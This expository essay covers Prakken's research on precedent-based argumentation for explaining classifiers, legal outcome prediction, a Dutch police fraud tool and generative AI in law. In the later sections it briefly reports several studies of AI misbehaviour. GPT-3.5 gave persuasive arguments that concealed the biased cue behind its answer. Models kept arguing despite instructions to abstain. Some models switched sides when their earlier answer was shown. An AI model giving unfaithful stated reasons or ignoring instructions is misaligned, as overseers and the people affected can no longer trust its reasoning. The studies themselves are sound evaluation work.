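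Many features come in degrees, and researchers call these *dimensions*. The plaintiff may have told five outsiders or twenty, and security may range from minimal to strict. Horty's later version forces an outcome if the new case is at least as favourable to the precedent's winner on every dimension as the precedent was. Suppose the plaintiff in Precedent 1 restricted visitors' entry and told twenty people, while the plaintiff in the open case only controlled access to the premises and told ten. The open case is stronger for the plaintiff on disclosure but weaker on security, a difference that the yes-or-no factors did not capture.

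Horty also has a "reason model", which takes account of the reasons a court gave for its decision. The work on classifiers uses the simpler "result model" described here, because a row of training data has a result but no reasons. Prakken has proposed his own treatment of dimensions. *Comparing alternative factor- and precedent-based accounts of precedential constraint* (Prakken, 2019) explains that, unlike the existing models, it does not require anyone to specify whether each value counts for or against the outcome. This is useful in practice, because people can agree that telling ten people is worse for the plaintiff than telling five, but will find it harder to say at what number disclosure starts to favour the defendant.

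### A dispute about a classifier's output

Prakken and Ratsma treat each training example as a precedent and the new input as a new case. Their method needs the training data, the classifier's output and which outcome each feature supports, but no access to the classifier's internal workings. The explanation is a dispute between a proponent and an opponent of the output.

Suppose a classifier has decided the open case above for the plaintiff.

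1. The proponent cites a precedent with the same outcome and as few relevant differences as possible, here Precedent 1.
2. The opponent can point out the differences: nobody deceived the plaintiff this time, and the product can be reverse-engineered. The opponent can also cite Precedent 2 as a counterexample.
3. The proponent replies that bribery can stand in for deception, because both are questionable ways to obtain a secret. Reverse engineering can stand in for "obtainable elsewhere", because either way the information was available.
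4. These replacements turn Precedent 1 into a case with exactly the factors of the new one. If the replacements are acceptable, the outcome is forced and the counterexample loses its force.

The proponent could also argue that one factor outweighs another, for instance that the bribery cancels out the reverse engineering. The explanation consists of the proponent's answers to everything the opponent could say, under the grounded semantics that ASPIC+ also uses. It is useful because it exposes the assumptions behind the outcome, so someone who thinks bribery is much less serious than deception can see which step to dispute.

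The proponent may also give an empty reply, which simply asserts that a difference does not matter, so the proponent can always win if there is a precedent to cite, even when the precedents force the opposite outcome. A justification therefore gives no assurance that the output is right, and a user has to look at what it assumes.

Prakken and Ratsma tried the method on 7,032 telecom customers who stayed or cancelled ("Churn"), 500 applications to master's programmes ("Admission") and 8,124 descriptions of edible or poisonous mushrooms. They inferred each feature's direction from its correlation with the outcome. In the full data sets, more than 90% of cases had a trivial explanation, meaning that some precedent had no relevant differences for the opponent to point out. Each case also had between 77 and 106 equally good precedents on average, so choosing which one to show was rather arbitrary.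 In samples of 500 cases from each set, only one case needed an empty reply no matter which of its best precedents the proponent cited.

Prakken and Ratsma then explained the outputs of real classifiers. On the admissions data, 95% of correct predictions had a trivial explanation, a precedent that fits perfectly, but only 69% of incorrect ones did, so a user could take the need for argument as a warning that the prediction may be wrong. On the full customer data the figures were 97% and 94%, so a trivial explanation there is almost no evidence that the prediction is correct. They did not test the explanations on users, and they say that the method's added value is not self-evident.

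### Do real data follow precedent?

The method assumes that past outcomes roughly respect the a fortiori constraint. Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, including Prakken, tested this assumption in *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* (2024). They counted a case as consistent if no other case forced the opposite outcome for it. They also compared two ways of finding each feature's direction: its own correlation with the outcome, and logistic regression, which estimates the effects of all features together.

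| Data | Cases | Consistent (correlation) | Consistent (regression) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 8,124 | 98.8% | 100% |
| Admission | 500 | 80.2% | 91.2% |
| Churn | 7,010 | 59.2% | 95.6% |
| Dutch tort law | 1,024 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Fictional welfare benefit | 99,988 | 71.1% | 48.5% |
| Reoffending (COMPAS data) | 5,873 | 8.1% | 8.1% |

Van Woerkom and colleagues interpret the jump for the customer data as a success for regression. But they also found that the number of *landmarks*, cases whose outcome no other case forces, rose from 1,259 to 6,009. Most customers' outcomes were then consistent in the sense that precedent did little to constrain them.

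The welfare data show how a bad description of the cases can produce inconsistency. The fictional benefit pays pensioners to visit a spouse in hospital. The hospital must be nearby if the spouse is an in-patient and far away if the spouse is an out-patient, so a greater distance doesn't always favour the same outcome. Leaving out distance, type of patient and sex, and adjusting the rule to match, raised consistency to 100%. The inconsistency arises because the constraint treats features as independent. Prakken and Sartor had pointed out this problem in 1998 with the example of a jogger who dislikes rain and dislikes heat but may enjoy a run when it is both hot and raining.

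The COMPAS data, published by the news organisation ProPublica in 2016, cover people arrested in Florida. COMPAS is a commercial program used in the United States to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The 8.1% is based on whether people reoffended, not on the program's scores. Two people account for much of the inconsistency. One was a 49-year-old woman with no earlier offences who reoffended. By the a fortiori constraint, almost everyone younger or with a longer record should have reoffended too, but 2,296 of them did not. The other was a 23-year-old man with 11 earlier offences who did not reoffend, although 1,765 people who seemed less likely to reoffend did.

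Van Woerkom and colleagues conclude that reoffending does not follow precedent, since nobody commits a crime, or refrains from one, because of what an earlier convict did. They expected judgments of risk to be more consistent with precedent. When they relabelled a simplified version of the data with a short rule based on age and earlier offences, consistency rose to 100%. This is weak evidence about human judgment, because under that rule youth and earlier offences can only raise the assessed risk, and such a rule cannot violate the constraint.

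In a separate study, *A Case-Based-Reasoning Analysis of the COMPAS Dataset*, Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024) found that COMPAS's raw risk scores were at most 1% consistent with the features ProPublica had collected. They attribute this to missing inputs. COMPAS also uses information such as drug problems and education, so two people who look alike in the published data may have had quite different inputs.

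The program also recommends a level of supervision, based mainly on its risk scores, which the data do include. These recommendations were 84% consistent with the raw scores and 100% consistent with the same scores on a ten-point scale. That should be impossible, because converting scores to a coarser scale can create conflicts between cases but cannot remove them. The researchers traced the anomaly to errors in the data. For example, one man's raw score of 0.11 had become an 8, while another's higher score of 0.14 had become a 7. They could not tell whether the conversion, the data entry or something else had caused the errors. As far as they knew, nobody had noticed the problem in eight years of research on the data set. This is the most practical result of this line of work, though it came from checking consistency rather than explaining decisions.

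### Adding knowledge about what matters

Prakken and Ratsma left open why one feature may make up for another. *Justifying Black-Box Predictions with Domain Knowledge* (Peters, Bex and Prakken, 2025) adds a layer of arguments that explains this. Its example is a classifier that labels an incident as terrorism. The precedent had five casualties and a simple weapon. The new incident has ten casualties but a sophisticated weapon, which in this example points away from terrorism. Expert knowledge supports an argument that casualties outweigh the weapon, but only if there are at least four. Other arguments can attack that preference, and the proponent may use it only if it survives.

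Experts seldom have such knowledge in this form, so Peters and colleagues derive candidate preferences partly by machine. They learn simple rules from the data and combine them with scores for how much each feature influenced the classifier. Experts can then dispute or change these preferences. The scores also tie the justification a little more closely to the classifier.

The structure of legal concepts is another source of reasons. Horty's constraint goes from basic facts to the outcome in one step, while lawyers reason through intermediate concepts. Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues generalised the constraint to several steps in *Hierarchical Precedential Constraint*, and *Hierarchical models of precedential constraint* develops the idea further. In the trade-secrets example, deception and bribery could each support the intermediate conclusion that the defendant used questionable means,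 which would then count for the plaintiff.

Trevor Bench-Capon objected that such models can give wrong outcomes, because different facts may establish an intermediate factor with different strengths. Suppose deception is much worse than bribery. If the model records only that the defendant used questionable means, a precedent about deception could force the outcome of a case about bribery. Prakken and van Woerkom (2025) reply in *Defending the hierarchical result models of precedential constraint* that Bench-Capon seems to treat intermediate factors as matters of degree in some of his examples. The version of the model with dimensions can represent those degrees, and they argue that it avoids the problem. The reply seems right for such examples, but someone has to decide how strongly each fact supports each concept, and lawyers may disagree about that as much as about the outcome.

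### A justification may not be the model's reason

The main objection to this method is that the classifier may have reached its output in some other way. Prakken and Ratsma concede that "the explanation can fully deviate from the way the prediction model works". They claim only to show the assumptions under which someone could justify the output. Peters, Bex and Prakken (2023) describe the method in the same terms.

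This makes the method a poor way to look for hidden discrimination. Suppose a bank's classifier refuses a customer a loan because of their postcode. The dispute might include a comparison with another refused applicant who had a similar income and similar debts. The customer could contest that comparison without ever learning about the postcode.

An explanation based on arguments and precedents is more useful to an official who has to decide whether to adopt a classifier's output, because the official needs good reasons for the decision, whatever happened inside the classifier. Appeal courts likewise assess a judge's written reasons as a justification, not as a report of how the judge reached a view. The analogy is imperfect, because people expect a court to follow its stated reasons in the next case, while nothing ensures that a classifier's later outputs will fit the arguments given for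 earlier ones. *Model- and data-agnostic justifications with a fortiori case-based argumentation* (2023) partly addresses this problem with a variant of the method in which the classifier's own earlier predictions can serve as precedents, so that a user can see whether it treats similar cases alike.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects more radically to using a separate system to explain a classifier. If the system is less accurate than the classifier, it may lead users away from correct predictions, and if it is just as accurate, the classifier is redundant. For high-stakes decisions, she would use models that people can understand from the start. Prakken and Ratsma answer that their system makes no predictions of its own and only argues for the classifier's output. This avoids the dilemma as she poses it, but does not show why an official should use an opaque model when an understandable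 one performs as well.

Prakken has since helped to test the alternative. Peters, Bex and Prakken (2026), in *An Exploration into A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation as an Interpretable Classification Approach*, use the disputes themselves to classify cases. They drop the empty reply, so a proponent can lose. The argument is the reason for the output unless the system can justify neither outcome, or both, in which case it defaults to the more common one. They report that the system performs comparably to decision trees, a standard interpretable method, on some tasks.

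If the data are inconsistent, so that precedents force both outcomes, the method can justify either one without having to explain away any differences. Prakken and Ratsma suggest warning the user when this happens and also showing cases with the opposite outcome. Their results support the warning. On the customer data, the best classifier scored 0.89 out of 1 on consistent cases and 0.72 on inconsistent ones, using a measure that combines precision and recall. *Justifications derived from inconsistent case bases using authoritativeness* (Peters, Bex and Prakken, 2022) presents later versions of the method that take account of how much authority a precedent has. This helps if a few odd decisions cause the conflict, as in the admissions data, where removing 16 of the 500 cases made the rest consistent. It cannot help with the reoffending data, where more than nine in ten cases conflict with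 another and a cited precedent gives little reason to expect the same outcome again.

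## Whether AI should predict, argue or decide legal cases

In a 2018 article, later translated as *Is the Robot Judge Near?* (2020), Prakken argued that predicting a judgment is a different task from giving one, so better predictions do not bring robot judges closer. He was disagreeing with some journalists and scholars who had concluded, around 2016, that programs trained on past judgments to predict new ones would soon replace judges. One Dutch professor said that computers would be deciding legal cases in 2030. The Dutch justice minister cited Prakken's article in a letter to parliament.

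### Predicting a judgment

Much of the excitement came from a 2016 program by Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues. It predicted with 79% accuracy whether the European Court of Human Rights would find that a state had violated a given article of the European Convention. The program counted word combinations in the Court's judgments and related them statistically to the outcomes, so it needed much of the text of the judgment it was supposed to predict. Judges write that text when they already know the result.

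A coin toss scores 50% on a yes-or-no question. Prakken adds that the Court finds a violation in 84% of such cases, so always predicting a violation would beat the program. This comparison is fair only if the program's test cases contained the same share of violations. Bex and Prakken (2020) point out in *The legal prediction industry* that this strategy would also get every case without a violation wrong. They have better evidence from a later program by Medvedeva and colleagues, which scored 75%. Its accuracy fell to between 58% and 68% when it learned only from cases older than the ones it had to predict, as it would in real use.

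In that follow-up study, the phrases that best predicted a violation were "district prosecution office", "the district prosecutor" and "the first applicant", none of which is a reason for finding a violation.

Judges have to justify their decisions on legal grounds, and a correlation is not a legal ground. Suppose a judge thinks it relevant that a defendant would lose his job if he went to prison. Unemployment correlates with where people live, so a program could learn to predict the sentence from the defendant's address. Its predictions might be accurate, but no court could justify sending a defendant to prison because he lives in the Bronx while giving his accomplice a conditional sentence because he lives on Manhattan's Upper East Side.

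Bex and Prakken argue that a program's accuracy in predicting judgments cannot show that it is better than a judge. Supporters of algorithmic judges sometimes point to medicine, where doctors may have to consult a program that recognises skin cancer better than they do. Bex and Prakken reply that the doctor and the program are both looking for cancer, and a microscope can show which of them is right. A program that predicts judgments is more like one that predicts what the doctor will say, which scores a success whenever it correctly predicts a misdiagnosis.

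They have no objection in principle to programs that estimate a fact the judge needs, such as the nitrogen emissions of a proposed activity or the risk that someone will reoffend. Courts would need rules for admitting these "algorithmic experts", as they have for human ones. The unnoticed errors in the COMPAS data are a good reason to insist on such rules. Litigants can also use predictions of case outcomes to decide whether to sue, and researchers can use them to look for bias in the courts.

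### The case for prediction

The best argument for giving judges predictions is equality. Similar cases should get similar results, whichever judge hears them. Some supporters think a program trained on many judgments could show a judge what a colleague with no lapses in rationality would decide.

Bex and Prakken (2021), in *On the relevance of algorithmic decision predictors for judicial decision making*, argue that a predictor's success rate for a class of cases does not carry over to a single case about which the judge knows more. They give the example of drawing a ball from an urn with 80% red balls and 20% blue ones. If that is all you know, you should expect red. But if you also know that the blue balls were put in last, that the urn wasn't shaken and that you are drawing from the top, you should expect blue. Likewise, a predictor may be right in all the clear cases and often wrong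 in the hard ones. The judge has to study a case to find out whether it is clear or hard, and can then decide it without the prediction.

This shows that the prediction is not the "normal" decision, from which a judge may depart only in special circumstances. But a judge who has studied a case still has some reason to look again if a usually accurate program then predicts a different outcome. Bex and Prakken fear that judges would feel pressure to follow the program and would think less hard. Only experiments with judges could show whether they more often re-examine the case or just follow the program.

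Requiring every judge to follow the same program would guarantee consistency, but the judges would all make the same mistakes. The program's measured accuracy would rise to 100% only because the judges copied it.

Giovanni Sartor asked Bex and Prakken what would follow if research showed that judges who always follow a predictive program make fewer mistakes in the long run than judges who look at the details of each case. In *Can Predictive Justice Improve the Predictability and Consistency of Judicial Decision-Making?*, they concede that if the aim is to minimise errors, there would be no principled reason against relying on the program. They compare this to a bank, which wants to limit its total losses on loans, while each customer wants the bank to consider their circumstances. Most legal procedures, they say, aim at justice in the individual case, and changing that aim would be a matter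 of legal policy.

The comparison with a bank makes the choice look easier than it is. Every wrong judgment is an injustice to somebody, so fewer errors would mean fewer people wronged. But if a predictor decided their cases, people would lose both a hearing on their own facts and a set of reasons they can appeal against. I think this loss is the real basis of Bex and Prakken's argument, and more accurate predictors would not weaken it.

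### The police fraud tool

In 2017 Frits Bakker, then president of the Dutch Council for the Judiciary, suggested automating only routine cases. Prakken replied that this works if the computer can establish the facts by itself and nobody has to interpret them, as with speeding. Many cases don't meet both conditions, even ones that a lawyer would call routine. A complaint about online fraud, for example, raises the question of whether the seller used "cunning tricks", and citizens can describe what happened in many ways.

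Floris Bex and his team at the Police Lab AI in Utrecht built a tool for the Dutch National Police that handles complaints about online fraud without deciding them. Prakken contributed the ASPIC+ framework. A citizen describes a problem with a web shop or online auction in ordinary language, and fairly simple language processing extracts the facts. The tool then builds arguments for and against fraud, using rules from legislation, case law and police experts. For example, it treats undelivered goods as a reason to suspect fraud and a well-known quality mark on the web shop as a reason not to. It works out which argument wins and advises the citizen whether to file a complaint.

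According to Prakken, the police receive tens of thousands of these complaints a year and the tool saves them a lot of work. That figure doesn't measure how many complaints the tool prevents or how often its advice is right. The tool is practical partly because the field is small enough for experts to write down the rules. It also doesn't have to settle what happened, since the police investigate after the citizen files. But if the tool wrongly advises someone not to file and they give up, no investigation will correct the error.

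### When more information would change nothing

A system that questions people needs a way to determine when to stop, and the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2022) describes one. The system first works out its advice from the information it has. It then checks whether the situation is *stable*, meaning that no missing information could change the advice. If it is stable, the advice is final. If not, the system identifies which uncertainties are *relevant*, a human analyst investigates them, and the cycle starts again. The analyst can also decide to stop.

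As a simplified example that does not use the police's actual rules, suppose undelivered goods are the only reason to conclude that there was fraud, and a quality mark outweighs that reason. If a citizen says the goods never came but does not mention a mark, the advice for now is to file. A mark would reverse that advice, so the situation is not stable and the system should ask about the mark. If the goods did arrive, there is no argument for fraud with or without a mark, and the system can stop.

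The obvious way to test for stability is to try every combination of answers, but twenty open yes-or-no questions already allow more than a million. Much of the research therefore goes into finding faster algorithms.

*Justification, stability and relevance for case-based reasoning with incomplete focus cases* (Odekerken, Bex and Prakken, 2023) applies the idea to precedents. It uses the a fortiori constraint, under which a new case must go the same way as a precedent if it is at least as strong for the side that won. Suppose a company won a trade-secrets case although it had told its secret to twenty outsiders, and a new case is otherwise at least as strong for the company. If the company told somewhere between five and fifteen outsiders this time, the precedent determines the outcome whatever the exact number, so the case is stable. If the number could be as high as thirty, someone has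 to find out whether it exceeds twenty.

In *Precedent-based reasoning with incomplete cases* (2023) they also allowed for gaps in the precedents themselves. Their journal article *Precedent-based reasoning with incomplete information for human-in-the-loop decision support* (2024, printed in March 2026) adds a test of *possibility*, which shows whether a particular outcome would contradict the precedents. This helps an analyst who cannot investigate further but may want to decide an unstable case anyway. At the time of Prakken's 2024 lecture, Daphne Odekerken was working with the Dutch police to put a precedent-based system into practice.

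Stability is a useful guarantee, but it covers only the questions the designers thought of. It does not show that the citizen's answers are true, that the program interpreted them correctly or that the rules are right.

### Prakken's advice on generative AI

In 2018 Prakken hoped that AI would soon become a "sparring partner" for lawyers, suggesting arguments and finding weak spots in their own. He expected this to come from combining models of legal argument with language processing. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, could argue for or against a legal claim without any such model. In the 2024 lecture he asked how well it did so.

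Prakken advised against using generative AI for substantive legal reasoning when serious interests are at stake, as in a court case, until sound research shows that it is reliable enough. Until then, he would use it at most for linguistic work such as translating, summarising and extracting information. One reason was that it made things up. Studies he cited found false legal information in 69% of GPT-3.5's answers and 43% of GPT-4's, though these figures are now out of date. Its answers were also inconsistent. He asked ChatGPT six times who had supervised his doctorate and got different wrong names each time.

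He also worried that a model's stated reason for an answer might not be what produced the answer. Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a series of multiple-choice questions to which the answer was always A. It then tended to choose A even when B was correct, and gave a substantive argument for A.

Exam results did not reassure Prakken. GPT-4 had passed a simulated American bar exam and ChatGPT had passed four law school exams with low marks, but ChatGPT had failed the Brazilian and Portuguese bar exams. An exam mark measures the quality of argument only indirectly, because it also depends on how much law the model knows. Failing the Portuguese exam, for example, may reflect a lack of Portuguese law in the training data rather than poor reasoning. A model may also have seen the questions and answers in training, since some old bar exams are freely available online.

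Prakken's alternative is a hybrid system in which a knowledge-based core does the legal reasoning. A language model would help the designers extract rules from legal texts, and would later translate the user's story into formal terms and the system's answer back into ordinary language. Prakken borrowed the idea of this "conversational interface" from the linguist Piek Vossen. Experts can inspect the core's rules and separately check its method of reasoning, whereas they can only test a language model's output.

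The weak point of this design is the translation of the citizen's story into formal facts. Deciding that a story describes "cunning tricks" already involves interpreting the law, a task that Prakken in 2018 called extremely difficult for a computer. If the language model gets it wrong, the core will reason correctly from a false premise. The user therefore has to be able to see and correct the formal version of the facts, but a citizen without legal training may not notice the mistake.

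Building the core is also difficult. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Judicial Requirements for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, say that writing down all the rules and exceptions of an entire legal system would be "a monumental undertaking". They recommend AI as an assistant in simple, repetitive cases and, like Prakken, as a "sparring partner" in complex ones.

Prakken concedes that purely generative systems may one day be reliable enough. He thinks models of legal argument would still be useful for writing better prompts and checking the systems' arguments.

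### Do his reasons hold for newer models?

In May 2025, Zhang, Gray and colleagues asked eight models, all now old, to argue trade-secrets cases from precedents (*Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention*). When there was something to argue, the models seldom invented factors, but they left out many relevant ones. GPT-4o did best, mentioning 85% of the available factors, while GPT-4o mini mentioned 42%. When the precedents had nothing in common with the new case, most models usually argued anyway, despite instructions to stop.

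Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the judges had disagreed. Four models acted as advocates, writing arguments for both sides, and 20 models or settings acted as judge. Each advocate argued a randomly chosen side, so consistent wins came from its arguments rather than the merits of its cases.

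Stronger advocates typically won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge. This is not an error rate, since a good judge should be open to persuasion. Swapping the order of the parties and their arguments changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials (11% to 18% for the large commercial models), which is more worrying.

Some of that is probably chance. Without any arguments, Gemini 3.1 Pro at its higher reasoning setting gave its usual answer 92% of the time. Two runs on the same case could therefore disagree up to about 15% of the time (2 × 0.92 × 0.08), which is more than the 11% that changed with the order. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 at its higher setting, the same calculation gives 6%, but 18% changed, so the order does seem to matter for that model. Neither chance nor order is an acceptable reason for a party to lose a case.

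A lawyer learns little from a sparring partner that gives in just because someone disagrees. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 received an argument against its earlier conclusion, without being reminded of that conclusion, it changed sides in 11% of trials. When the conversation included its earlier answer, it changed sides in 55%. GPT-5.1 at medium effort changed sides less often when its earlier answer was included, in 11% of trials rather than 17%.

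Prakken's point about validation has held up well. Suttle and Lillis asked two law graduates which of two arguments for the same side would be more likely to persuade a judge. The graduates agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs, hardly more than chance. Until experts agree more on what makes a good argument, an AI system's high score for legal argument will be hard to interpret.

His worry about a model's stated reasons also has some support. Suttle and Lillis noticed that a model occasionally named a winner that seemed to contradict the reasoning it had just given, though they did not check all 24,000 trials to count these cases. A reader can see such a contradiction, but nothing in GPT-3.5's arguments for A revealed the real reason.

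In his work on classifiers, Prakken accepts justifications that may be unrelated to how the classifier works. This fits with his worry about language models only if a person makes the decision. If the model decides, its hidden reasons determine the outcome, and a good written argument does not make up for that.

### Hybrid systems and hybrid intelligence

A hybrid system combines different techniques inside a machine, such as a rule-based core and a language model. *Hybrid intelligence* means people and AI working together so that each makes up for the other's weaknesses. A lawyer testing a draft argument on a purely generative model could count as hybrid intelligence, but a hybrid system that decided cases alone would not.

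Prakken takes part in the Dutch Hybrid Intelligence Centre, a 19-million-euro research programme, and co-wrote its 2020 research agenda with many others. The agenda calls for AI that is collaborative, adaptive, responsible and explainable. He contributes to these aims mainly through work on explanation and argument, which includes supervising, with Bart Verheij and Davide Grossi, van Woerkom's 2025 doctoral thesis on a fortiori reasoning.

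The work on hybrid systems continues at Utrecht under Bex. AlgoSoc's *Correct Legal Reasoning in Artificial Intelligence* describes a 2026–2027 project on what makes an AI system's legal reasoning sound and how to evaluate it. The project will also explore systems that combine language models with explicit legal knowledge.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Prakken also had a legal reason for wanting better validation. The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies AI as high-risk if it helps judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. Its preamble says that AI may support judges but that a human must make the final decision.

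The EU AI Act supports accountability by requiring the makers of high-risk systems to document them, build in automatic logs, explain their limits to users and make human oversight possible. Its most important provision for contestability is Article 86, which lets people seriously affected by a decision based on a high-risk system ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Any challenge to the decision then follows the ordinary rules on objections and appeals.

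The kinds of argument Prakken studies are well suited to setting out the main elements of a decision. Explaining the system's role is harder if the justification was made separately from the output, because someone also has to explain what the system did. A knowledge-based core can supply both explanations because it uses its arguments to reach the result.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date when most duties for high-risk AI systems would start to apply. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for uses such as justice and law enforcement to December 2027 at the latest. The police fraud tool may not be subject to these duties, because the Act's list for law enforcement covers only certain uses of AI, such as evaluating the reliability of evidence.
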